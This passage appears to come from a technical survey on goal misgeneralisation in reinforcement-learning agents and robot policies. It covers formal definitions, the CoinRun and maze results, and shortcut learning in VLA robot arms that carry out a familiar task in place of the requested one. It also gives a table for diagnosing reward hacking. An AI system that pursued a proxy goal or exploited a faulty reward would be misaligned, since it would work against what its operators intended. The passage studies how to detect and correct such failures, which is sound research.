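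The order of training mattered too. A policy that learned to reach one object and then trained on another still partly preferred the features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and the new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young could predict these preferences from the training history alone, using a model with only a few parameters. Many robot policies also learn in stages, from web data to demonstrations to reward, so an early habit might persist despite a later and better signal. This is a guess, since the experiments used small networks in eight-by-eight mazes.

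### Agents and devices

To say that a policy has the wrong goal, one needs a way to tell a goal from a mere habit. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the policy trained on, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward it appears to optimise. They then ask whether a trajectory τ, the record of one rollout, is better explained by an agent that pursues some goal or by a device that responds to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. The comparison uses two averages:

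p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R)·p(τ | R), over possible goals R,

p_dev(τ) = Σ η(d)·p(τ | d), over possible devices d.

Here η is the prior weight of each goal or device. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its true reward is low in the new environment and p_agt is, on average, greater than p_dev for its trajectories.

The calculation uses a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each reachable square is a possible goal, and all goals have equal weight. An agent takes the best step towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and a random step otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device detects only whether the square ahead is empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and it has one fixed move for each case. Its random steps are treated in the same way as the agent's.

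Suppose a policy crosses an empty grid in a straight line from the left edge to the right. An agent whose goal is the last square would do this, and so would a device with the rule "if the square ahead is empty, go right". The trajectory is equally probable under either explanation. But the goal is one of 400 and has a prior weight of 1/400, while a quarter of all devices have that rule, so the device explanation is about 100 times as probable.

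Now suppose the policy takes the only short route through a maze, in 20 steps, and that the best device predicts just 12 of those steps. The agent explanation has a probability of at least

(1/400) × ∫₀¹ (1 − ¾ε)²⁰ dε ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

For the best device, the integral is

∫₀¹ (1 − ¾ε)¹² (¼ε)⁸ dε ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹¹,

and the average over all devices cannot be higher. The agent explanation is now about two million times better. What earns a policy the description "goal-directed" is that it reaches the same place by routes that no simple reaction would produce.

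### Capabilities that survive

Shah and colleagues base their definition on capabilities instead. A policy is capable of a task in some setting if a small amount of further training, or another quick adjustment, would make it do the task well there, compared with learning the task from nothing. Goal misgeneralisation then requires three things in the new setting:

1. The policy has the capabilities that the intended goal calls for.
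2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The first condition has no counterpart in Langosco and colleagues' definition. A CoinRun policy might run right with great skill but be unable to turn round to fetch a coin without learning the movement from scratch. Langosco and colleagues would count its failure as goal misgeneralisation if its trajectories looked goal-directed enough, whereas Shah and colleagues would count it as a capability failure. The definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* agrees with Shah and colleagues' on this point, because it also requires the policy to be capable in the new setting.

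There is some evidence about which description fits CoinRun. Armstrong and colleagues found that training for 100,000 more steps with a reward for the coin raised the collection rate to 71.70%. The original training took 200 million steps, so this improvement after so little retraining suggests that the agent already had much of the necessary skill. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and set no threshold for "quickly".

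### Disputes over ascribing a goal

Both definitions infer the goal from behaviour, so one can object that the goal exists only in the observer's description. Koch and colleagues accept most of this. For them, a policy has a behavioural objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does. Brown and Young's results support this reply, since scores fitted to some choices did predict others. But several descriptions can fit the same behaviour. "Move right", "reach the end wall" and "go where the coin used to be" all fit the basic CoinRun result. The researchers examined which parts of the image most affected the network's estimate of future reward, and the end wall appeared to matter more than the coin. They could not rule out that the coin also mattered somewhat.

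The agent-and-device test makes the question more exact, but the result depends on which devices one allows. A device that could detect obstacles two squares ahead and jump over them would explain much of CoinRun play without any goal. The test is still usable, but calling a policy "goal-directed" only compares it with a chosen set of simpler explanations.

A more serious objection is that any failure can be redescribed as success at some other goal. The policy with the upside-down view got stuck near the top of the map, for example, and could be described as having the goal of staying there. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the policy perform nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task and visibly retain skills. Langosco and colleagues' prior has a similar effect because it spreads weight over every possible goal, leaving little for one invented to explain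 a particular failure. Neither approach draws a precise boundary, and what counts as "non-trivial" is a matter of judgement. This hardly matters for the CoinRun and sphere policies, which are far from the boundary, but a robot that hesitates between two drawers and then opens the wrong one would be harder to classify.

The definitions also need a standard for failure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never say what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues give no formal reference level either, though they show a random policy for comparison in two examples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the shortfall from the best possible policy. This measure is precise, but it cannot distinguish a policy that does harm from one that is only less useful than it could be.

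Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference levels. The baseline value V₀ is what happens if nobody deploys the policy. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, and it is usually much lower, because it lacks the benefits of everything people have already arranged to suit themselves. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

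V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

In their grid example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so a performance of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

The two main demonstrations differ when compared with running no policy at all. The CoinRun policy collects 59% of the coins by accident, which is better than collecting none. The sphere-following policy scored below zero, so its users would have done better to leave it switched off. A robot that goes to the wrong drawer could be better or worse than no robot, depending on what it knocks over.

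No learner could have known that the coin mattered and the wall did not, so one might also call the test unfair. Koch and colleagues agree that the two were indistinguishable in training and say that this is what makes the problem hard. A designer needs a deployed policy to do the right thing in the new setting, whether or not a failure is the learner's fault. The objection is stronger when such tests are used to estimate risk. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were built to show the failure and so reveal little about how likely it is in practice.

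### Breaking the tie in training

The CoinRun results suggest varying whatever stayed fixed during training, but Shah and colleagues note that somebody has to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before deployment. The CoinRun researchers knew that the coin's position was the problem because they had created the problem themselves.

A readable policy may help people find such a gap. SYMPOL, a method described in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), trains policies as decision trees. In a small grid world where the goal and the lava never moved, the learned tree showed that the policy had solved that one layout but had not learned to look for the goal. Such trees are easy to inspect in a grid world, but a policy that works from camera images is far harder to write as a tree.

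### Several hypotheses about the reward

Instead of guessing what to vary, a system can work out several rewards that fit its training and ask which one is right. Armstrong and colleagues did this for CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm called ACE:

1. The policy trains on ordinary levels, which supply examples of situations that brought reward and situations that did not.
2. It explores 50 levels with moved coins, mostly moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps. It receives no reward there.
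3. ACE compares the new images with the old ones and produces two candidate rewards. In this experiment, one corresponded to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the right one.
5. The policy trains for 100,000 more steps in the new levels on the chosen reward.

A "prudent" variant skips the person and trains on the average of the two candidates.

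| Policy | Test levels in which it collected the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward movement | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

A single choice by a person improved the result by about six points over the prudent variant. The paper's subtitle refers to solving goal misgeneralisation, which is too strong for a policy that still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The method also requires images from the new conditions before deployment, and the right reward must be among the candidates. Two candidates were enough in CoinRun, where the coin and the end wall are the only plausible goals. In a kitchen, the material, height, colour and position of a handle could each add a candidate.

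Other studies supply the missing information in different ways. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention two examples. Starace (2023) described the task to the policy in words to favour the right goal. Trinh and colleagues (2024) let the policy request help from an expert in unfamiliar situations, with a penalty for asking. A description in words helps only if the policy uses it, and instructions have little effect on what some robot policies do.

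### Training for the worst level

Abdel Sadek and colleagues train policies to minimise their maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. The usual objective is to maximise average return over a fixed mix of levels, so a rare level hardly counts. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy tries to reduce it.

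A mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to run there wherever the cheese is. An adversary that chooses levels for high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the policy's return, can then move the cheese elsewhere. The regret is large on such levels, and the policy has to train on them until it follows the cheese. An adversary that looked only for low returns might wall off the cheese instead. Every policy fails in those mazes, so they have no regret and the policy learns nothing from them.

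If a policy can see the whole level, it could in principle play every level perfectly and have no regret in any of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, including levels that were very rare in training. Unlike the earlier theorem about average return, this guarantee does not depend on α.

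Real training only approximates this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it in three grid worlds. They varied the share of levels that distinguish the two goals from 0.001% to 10%, and also ran tests at 0% and 100%. The table shows roughly how large that share had to be before policies learned the right goal through ordinary training.

| Grid world | True goal | Wrong goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
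|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2% share that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal with a share of 1%, and some did so with less. The strongest version, which also edits levels to make new ones and uses the best possible return for each, was very robust in all three worlds at every share above zero.

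On a real task, nobody knows the best possible return, so the practical versions estimate it as the highest return the policy has achieved in each level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where the policy rarely gets a high return in a test-like maze by chance. The estimate is then too low, so the method underestimates the regret and the adversary chooses the wrong levels. With this estimate, the version that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

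When no training level distinguished the goals, the methods in the main experiments had nothing to amplify. They could succeed only if the edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. For the drawer robot, the simulator would need to be able to put steel handles on other drawers, which requires a designer who thought of making handles adjustable. The reward also has to be right in these unusual levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that rewards are more likely to be misspecified in rare cases. An adversary that searches for high regret under a faulty reward would concentrate training on the levels where the reward is wrong.

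## Robots that do a familiar task in place of the one requested

The policies that pursued wrong goals in CoinRun and the mazes were trained with a reward. Most robot policies learn mainly from demonstrations, which can leave the same ambiguity about the goal. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, robot arms given a new instruction skilfully carried out a task from their training instead. Most of the researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that predicted the right action in training but does not determine it.

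### Causal confusion

An early analysis, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), uses the example of a network that learns to drive from camera images. If the dashboard is visible, the images show a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for more than a moment, so the light predicts the driver's next action very well, and the network can fit the recordings by braking whenever the light is on. But on the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the network may never start braking. A network trained with the dashboard masked has to rely on seeing pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

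To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the image. The policy that could see the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that could not, but it scored lower when it played. De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A car that received its own past path as an input had a lower prediction error (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989), but it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions as a car without that input. The problem does not show up in held-out demonstrations because they come from the same driver, and the brake light still comes on when that driver brakes.

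Their remedy is to train one network with random subsets of its inputs masked, so that it contains a policy for each possible set of causes. The researchers then run these policies and compare their returns, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. Both options require more than the recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a method that needs only the recordings for one common case, where a policy learns to repeat its previous action. This works because the researchers know in advance which information is misleading.

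*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) groups cars that fail to brake with robots that rely on the camera's viewpoint or ignore their instructions. The car's failure is one of capability, since it does nothing else competently, but the robots often keep their skills. According to the paper, each case has so far needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert during training.

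### The camera in place of the instruction

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. The policies consistently reached for a Coke can instead. All three had trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines many separately collected datasets. The spoon task comes from one of these, Bridge, and the Coke can task appears only in another, RT-1.

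The researchers then produced a similar failure on a physical AgileX PIPER arm. They fine-tuned π0, a VLA pretrained on large robot datasets, on two sets of 20 demonstrations. In one set, the instruction was to put a tissue bag on a plate, and the camera was on the left. In the other, the instruction named a snack bag, and the camera was on the right. Both bags were always on the table. When the researchers paired either instruction with the other camera, the arm often moved the bag that had gone with that camera in the demonstrations.

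Xing and colleagues used video to score each trial 1 if the arm clearly followed the camera, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the requested task. The average score was 0.6, and the arm succeeded in 20% of trials.

Large robot datasets contain many links of this kind. Of the 182,158 tasks that the researchers counted in Open X-Embodiment, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks. A policy can therefore often narrow down the task from an image of the laboratory, without using the instruction.

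### How much the camera reveals

Let u be a factor that matters for the task, such as the object to pick up, and let v be one that does not, such as the camera position. The entropy H of a factor measures its uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for a factor with one value, 1 for two equally likely values and 3 for eight. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing v reduces the uncertainty about u. Xing and colleagues use a normalised version,

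Ī(u, v) = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Suppose the training data consist of two equally large sub-datasets that share no objects and no camera positions. Within each one, the object and the camera vary independently. Then

Ī = 4 / (C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂)

is the sum of the entropies within the sub-datasets.

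The formula holds because the camera position reveals which sub-dataset a demonstration comes from and nothing else about the object. That is a choice between two equal halves, so I = 1 bit. The uncertainty about the object consists of the same bit plus the average uncertainty within a half:

H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2.

The same holds for v, so H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, and dividing 2·I = 2 by this sum gives 4/(C + 4).

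| Equally likely values of each factor, per sub-dataset | C | Ī | Uncertainty about the object once the camera is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 8 | 12 | 0.25 | 3 bits |

The mutual information is 1 bit in every row, so the camera identifies the half however much variety each half contains. More variety makes the camera a poorer substitute for the instruction, because identifying the half still leaves eight possible objects to pick up.

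Sharing values between the halves weakens the link between camera and object. Suppose each half has one camera and two equally common objects. If the four objects are all different, Ī is 0.67. If one object appears in both halves, Ī is 0.4. The paper also derives an upper bound for overlapping sub-datasets, which falls to 0 when they share every value. But the proof holds only if each shared value is equally common in both halves. Suppose object and camera are chosen independently within each half, and the first object and first camera each appear in 90% of one half's demonstrations but 10% of the other's. Ī is still about 0.32 even though the halves share every value, so recording every object with every camera is not enough to remove the link if the proportions differ.

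### Testing the formula

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a Franka arm moves household objects. They divided the tasks between two sub-datasets with different camera angles and starting positions for a bowl, then tested each position with the other sub-dataset's angles. A small VLA, a fine-tuned π0 and a diffusion policy all relied on the camera angle when each sub-dataset covered a narrow range of angles. Wider ranges, or ranges closer together, reduced this reliance and raised success from zero. More varied bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not the diffusion policy, which received no instruction.

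Added variety can also make the problem worse. When the researchers went from two camera angles to ten but gave every task its own angle, the small VLA's success on the crossed tests dropped to zero.

On the physical arm, the researchers tried two ways of breaking the link between camera and bag: recording a third object with both cameras, and using an image-generation model to show every original demonstration from the other camera's position.

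| Training data for π0 | Average camera-following score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, seen by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views instead | 0.15 | 55% |

In the second row, nobody had demonstrated either bag from the other camera's position, but adding the third object was enough for the policy to learn that the camera did not determine the task. With only ten trials per condition, the difference between 75% and 55% is uncertain, but the improvement from 20% is large.

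The formula describes when the data make a shortcut possible, but the network's learning biases also influence whether the policy learns it. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the camera-angle experiment with more VLAs. SmolVLA, which has under half a billion parameters, showed no reliance on the angle, but the much larger π0 did rely on it. Of the SmolVLA variants, the one with π0's vision-language model was the most susceptible. The vision-language model with the best general benchmark results also produced a policy that often followed the camera angle.

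### Measuring skill and choice of target separately

A robot that drops the right object and one that carries off the wrong object both count as failures, so a success rate alone doesn't show which happened. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) therefore used three measures to test a simulated arm that had to grasp a named object from among five. They counted how often the arm held the named object at the end, how often it grasped any object, and how often its gripper finished within 5 centimetres of the named object. The table shows the results for SmolVLA, over 100 rollouts per row.

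| Placement of the objects | Grasped the named object | Grasped anything | Finished near the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each in its own 4 × 6 cm region | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 × 12 cm regions | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| 12 × 16 cm regions | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on the table | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Small regions, familiar object-region pairs | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Small regions, new object-region pairs | 0% | 31% | 2% |

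For the last two rows, the policy was trained with each object in three of the five regions and tested with it in the other two. Training included every object and every region, but the policy almost never approached the named object in a region that was new for that object. It still grasped something in 31% of rollouts, which suggests that it had learned where each object usually was rather than how to find it.

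The row for random placement is weaker evidence of a wrong goal. The arm grasped anything in only 12% of these rollouts, so most were also failures of skill. Emukpere and colleagues describe the arm moving smoothly and confidently towards seemingly arbitrary places. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations did not help SmolVLA in this condition, and the larger π0.5 improved only slightly. Random placement removed the location shortcut from the data, but the policy still did not learn to locate objects.

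Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, kept the familiar LIBERO scenes and changed the instruction to request another task that was possible there. Their new benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks, some with objects that had been in the background during training and some with entirely new ones. They also ran the original tasks with no instruction.

| Policy | Original task, with instruction | Original task, no instruction | New instruction: does the new task | New instruction: does the original task |
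|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column shows robots completing a whole task that nobody had asked for, which distinguishes these failures from clumsiness. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports a more extreme result for the FastWAM policy. When the instruction named a different object in the scene, the arm went for the original object in 98.3% of rollouts and for the named one in 0.5%.

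In another test, Fang, Feng and colleagues removed the object that belonged to the original task but kept the instructions the same. Average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had been distracting the robots from tasks they could sometimes do.

The problem also appeared on a physical Franka arm. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations with the middle of three identical cups and one demonstration each with the left and right cups. The gripper then touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials for the left cup and 30% for the right.

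### When the instruction selects the wrong behaviour

Vision overriding language, the cause Fang, Feng and colleagues propose, explains only some of these failures. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 381 rollouts in which π0.5 faced a changed scene or instruction. In 69% of them, the robot followed a familiar behaviour: it repeated the original task (52% of all rollouts), carried out another task from its training (15%), or mixed the two. It followed the changed requirement at least approximately in 27% and moved without any coherent plan in only 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the rollouts and agreed fairly well with the first labeller.

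In the 15% of cases, the new wording led the robot to a different familiar task, which is hard to explain if the robot ignores language. The instruction influenced which task the robot chose, but the choice was still wrong.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the arm was replaying a fixed movement. When they moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm often went to the target's old position and reached the wrong object. When they combined the two changes, the arm adjusted its movement to reach the displaced wrong object in all nine tests. The robot was using its camera to guide its movement, but not to decide which object to reach for.

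Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, designed a test that separates the influence of the scene from that of the instruction. They kept a familiar scene but requested an object that had usually been somewhere else in training. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene and went to the target of the original task. π0, its variant π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to the place they had memorised for the requested object's name, even though the object was no longer there.

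These results fit the LIBERO figures, where OpenVLA-OFT kept most of its success when given no instruction and π0 lost most of it. They also show that a policy that avoids one shortcut can still take another. SmolVLA had not relied on the camera angle in Gerigk and colleagues' experiment, but here it followed the scene.

When π0.5 goes to a moved object's old position, it might be unable to find the object, or it might find the object and go to the old position anyway. To distinguish these, Zhang, Li and colleagues examined attention, the weights that determine how much one part of a network's input draws on another. In π0.5, but not in π0, the attention from the object's name shifted to the object's new position.

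An instruction can affect π0.5's actions directly or through its effect on how the network processes the image. The researchers blocked each route in turn over 200 rollouts with moved objects. The arm reached the moved object in 29 rollouts with neither route blocked, in none with the image route blocked, and in 64 with the direct route blocked. π0.5 was therefore already using its ability to locate the object, but the direct influence of the words usually directed the arm towards the old place. In the original scenes, the arm still made 199 of 200 reaches with the direct route blocked. Both routes led to the same place there, so ordinary testing could not reveal the conflict.

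### Goal misgeneralisation or a failure to understand language

The demonstrations in these studies were correct, and a robot that completes the original task under a new instruction is competently pursuing something other than the intended goal. Whether this meets Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation depends on their remaining condition, capability. A robot that cannot connect "snack bag" with the right object lacks an ability that the requested task requires, even if it handles the tissue bag well.

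There is some evidence that training damages the ability to locate named objects. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, report that fine-tuning on robot actions can erode the general reasoning of the original vision-language model. The missing shift of attention in π0 also suggests damage, and blocking either route did not make π0 reach the moved objects. Its failures there look more like a loss of this ability.

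The case for goal misgeneralisation is stronger for π0.5. It could locate moved objects, and blocking one route made it reach them more often without further training. Fang, Feng and colleagues also tested it on four less familiar tasks with the Franka arm. It succeeded in 3 of 40 trials without demonstrations, 8 of 40 after fine-tuning on one demonstration per task, and 22 of 40 after fine-tuning on two. By Shah and colleagues' standard, such quick learning suggests that the policy already had much of the capability.

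One can still object that a memorised link between an instruction and a place is too simple to count as a goal. Langosco and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices makes this objection more precise. A rule such as "go to the usual place for this name, then grasp what is there" might explain many of these rollouts without any goal. Following an object that has moved 10 centimetres is some evidence against a fixed movement, but it is much weaker evidence of a goal than reaching the same object by a long detour would be.

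The term "shortcut learning" avoids this dispute because it describes what the policy relies on, whatever behaviour results. It also covers the car that waits for its own brake light, which drives incompetently as a result.

### Correcting the policy without new demonstrations

If a policy already has the necessary skill, changing how it uses the instruction may be enough. Fang, Feng and colleagues compute one action with the instruction, a_with, and one from the images alone, a_without, and exaggerate the difference:

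a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

If the arm would move 10 centimetres to the left without an instruction and 6 centimetres with one, setting ω = 1.5 makes it move only 4 centimetres. When a separately trained network supplied the images-only action, π0.5's success rate on new instructions in LIBERO-CF rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the share of rollouts in which it completed the original task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. Very large values of ω make the movements less accurate.

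This method strengthens all of the instruction's effects, including its tendency to send the robot to a memorised place. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead strengthen the effect the instruction has through the image and remove its direct effect on the robot's actions. On LIBERO tests with moved objects, this raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Other methods change the training. Gerigk and colleagues add a classifier trained to identify the task from the images, and train the visual part of the network to make this difficult, so that the instruction becomes a more reliable cue than the images. In their tests, this often eliminated the shortcut. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that robot data pairs a single instruction with a whole sequence of images and actions. They first train the action-generating part of the network without language, then add the instructions. Their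 best version averaged 27% on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects or changes the requested one, compared with 11% for π0.5 and 0% for π0.

Some very low published scores on this benchmark may exaggerate the problem. In one test with changed instructions, Xu and colleagues report a 1% success rate for π0.5, while Chen and colleagues measured 53% after correcting how the benchmark delivers instructions. That correction may explain part of the gap.

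### Changing the demonstrations

The alternative is to change the data so that the shortcut no longer works. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as increasing the information that the instruction adds about the action beyond what the image provides. The instruction adds 0 bits if every picture of a cabinet comes with the same task, but 2 bits if each picture comes with four equally likely instructions that require different actions.

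Their method creates such alternatives from existing recordings:

1. A vision-language model looks at a moment in the recording and proposes something else the robot could have done, such as turning right at a table.
2. It also translates the proposal into a simple command, such as "turn right".
3. A separate policy trained on simple commands generates the actions, and the new instruction and actions join the training data.

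On 27 navigation tasks with a physical robot, the added data raised success by 27 points, roughly doubling it. It also doubled a physical arm's success when other objects were present. Without other objects, policies trained with and without the added data performed similarly, since the scene already made the task clear. People judged only about 70% of the new labels correct, so the data can help despite many errors.

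Xing and colleagues instead edited images from an experiment in which a banana was always recorded with one camera and a tablecloth, and a watermelon with another camera and no tablecloth. They cut out each fruit and pasted it into the other's scenes. On the physical arm, this reduced the average shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25.

Glossop and colleagues keep the image and vary the instruction, which mainly counteracts a reliance on the scene. Chen and colleagues do the reverse, keeping the instruction and varying the scene so that the robot has to act differently. This counteracts memorised places. They also train on matching pairs of scenes in the same update. On a physical UR5e arm, they compared policies that each had 400 demonstrations:

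| Demonstrations | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions |
|---|---|---|
| One layout, repeated | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Four layouts | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Four layouts, trained in pairs | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The number of demonstrations was the same in every row, so the improvement came from their variety and, to a lesser extent, from the pairing. In simulation, even with all the original LIBERO demonstrations instead of a quarter of them, success was at least 34 points lower on changed tasks than on familiar ones.

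The new scenes also have to make clear which action is right. In one early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored simulated scenes from front to back. This changed the required movements but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right instead, or also shifting the objects, avoided this.

Even with good additional data, a robot learns to follow only the parts of an instruction that vary in those data. In the simulated tasks where a robot had to put a bowl somewhere, the extra demonstrations varied the destination. When Chen and colleagues then named a new destination, the robot wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 rollouts, down from 29 of 30. But every instruction in that part of the data had mentioned a bowl, and the robot still picked up the bowl when the researchers asked for a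 different object.

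## Telling the three failures apart in a given robot

A robot that picks up a bowl when asked for another object may have trained on a faulty reward, may have learned the wrong goal from a good training signal, or may be unable to recognise the other object. A single rollout can look the same in all three cases. To find the cause, engineers need to know how the training signal scores the behaviour, how well the behaviour does the actual task, and whether either changes in new conditions.

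### Two scores in two sets of conditions

The basic procedure uses the robot's own rollouts:

1. Run the policy in its training conditions and in the new conditions where it went wrong.
2. Score every rollout with the proxy reward, using the same code or reward model as in training.
3. Score every rollout again with an independent measure of the task.
4. Note whether the robot acts competently, and on which object.

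The independent measure can come from the simulator's record of object positions, or from people who watch the physical robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real task measures separately from the reward. The measure must not share the proxy's weakness. For example, people who watched the simulated grasping hand through the training camera would probably have approved the false grasps again.

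| Scores in training conditions | Scores in new conditions | Behaviour in new conditions | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy high, true low | Any | Any | Reward hacking | A camera score accepts any open drawer, and the robot opens the upper one because it is easier to reach |
| Both high | Both low | Competent | Goal misgeneralisation | A sensor rewards only the middle drawer, and the robot opens whichever drawer has a steel handle |
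| Both high | Proxy high, true low | Competent | Misspecified reward that training never exposed | A camera score accepts any open drawer, but in training all the other drawers were locked |
| Both high | Both low | Disordered | Capability failure | The gripper closes on air beside the handle |

The true reward in the first row has to count wrong-object failures as well as successes. The drawer policies that Luo and colleagues tuned with Robometer succeeded more often than before but also had more wrong-object failures, which the success rate alone would have hidden. The first row also assumes that there is a reward. For a robot trained only on demonstrations, the nearest equivalent is agreement with the operator, and in new conditions someone has to ask what the operator would do.

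The proxy reward can also drop in new conditions while the true reward stays high. In that case the policy still works, but the proxy measures the scene incorrectly, perhaps because the lighting is different. This does no harm until someone uses the proxy for further training.

A robot can fail because it chose the wrong object or because it could not reach or grasp the right one, so a success rate is not enough to judge its competence. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 policies trained on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. In two of the test scenes, the policies succeeded less than 10% of the time. When the instruction asked for the block on a plate, the only object the robot moved more than 5 centimetres was a wrong one in 71.8% of failures. When it asked for the block behind a can, the robot moved nothing that far in 60.1% of failures. The first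 result suggests that the policies chose the wrong target, while the second could easily come from trouble reaching or grasping. The distance threshold helps exclude accidental contact. In 15 of the 21 successful rollouts where the robot first touched a wrong object, that object moved less than 5 centimetres.

The agent-and-device comparison can quantify this judgement in a small grid world. Langosco and colleagues used it to calculate the probability that example routes through a maze came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.9999 for a route to the goal's old position and 0.07 for the route of a policy that got stuck after its starting point moved. The calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments, so people still have to judge a robot arm by watching what it does.

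### Changing one thing at a time

The table describes a pattern of failure but does not identify what the robot is responding to. To find out, engineers can change one feature of the situation and see whether the robot's behaviour changes too.

The simplest change is to move an object. If the steel handle moves to another drawer and the robot goes there, it is probably using the handle to choose the drawer. Such a test rules out only goals that would have made the robot act differently in the new arrangement. Moving the coin in CoinRun, for example, showed that the policy was not pursuing the coin, but it could still have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by letting the character pass through the wall. It passed through all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports "move right".

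Another option is to keep the scene and change the instruction. Removing the instruction altogether shows how well the robot can do from the scene alone. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. Success in familiar scenes is therefore very weak evidence that a robot follows instructions. The result depends heavily on the tasks. Fang, Feng and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT, tested without instructions, succeeded 98.2% of the time on one set of LIBERO tasks but only 10.0% of the time on a set that shares a single scene. Even on that set, the drop in success without instructions shows only that the words affect the robot, since it can also respond to an object's name by going to a memorised place.

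Li and colleagues used a stricter test. They restarted the simulator from the same state several times, naming a different object each time, and counted the state as passed only if the robot moved the named object first every time. A robot that always moves the same object fails. A robot that chooses at random passes 25% of the time with two objects and about 4% with three, or 16% on average over the ten scenes. The researchers left out one policy that does not take ordinary instructions and one that almost never completed its training tasks. The other ten passed in only 3.9% of 1,000 states, and in 68% they moved the same object whatever the instruction. An agent based on the language model GPT-6 passed in 44 of 50 states, so the requests were clear and feasible.

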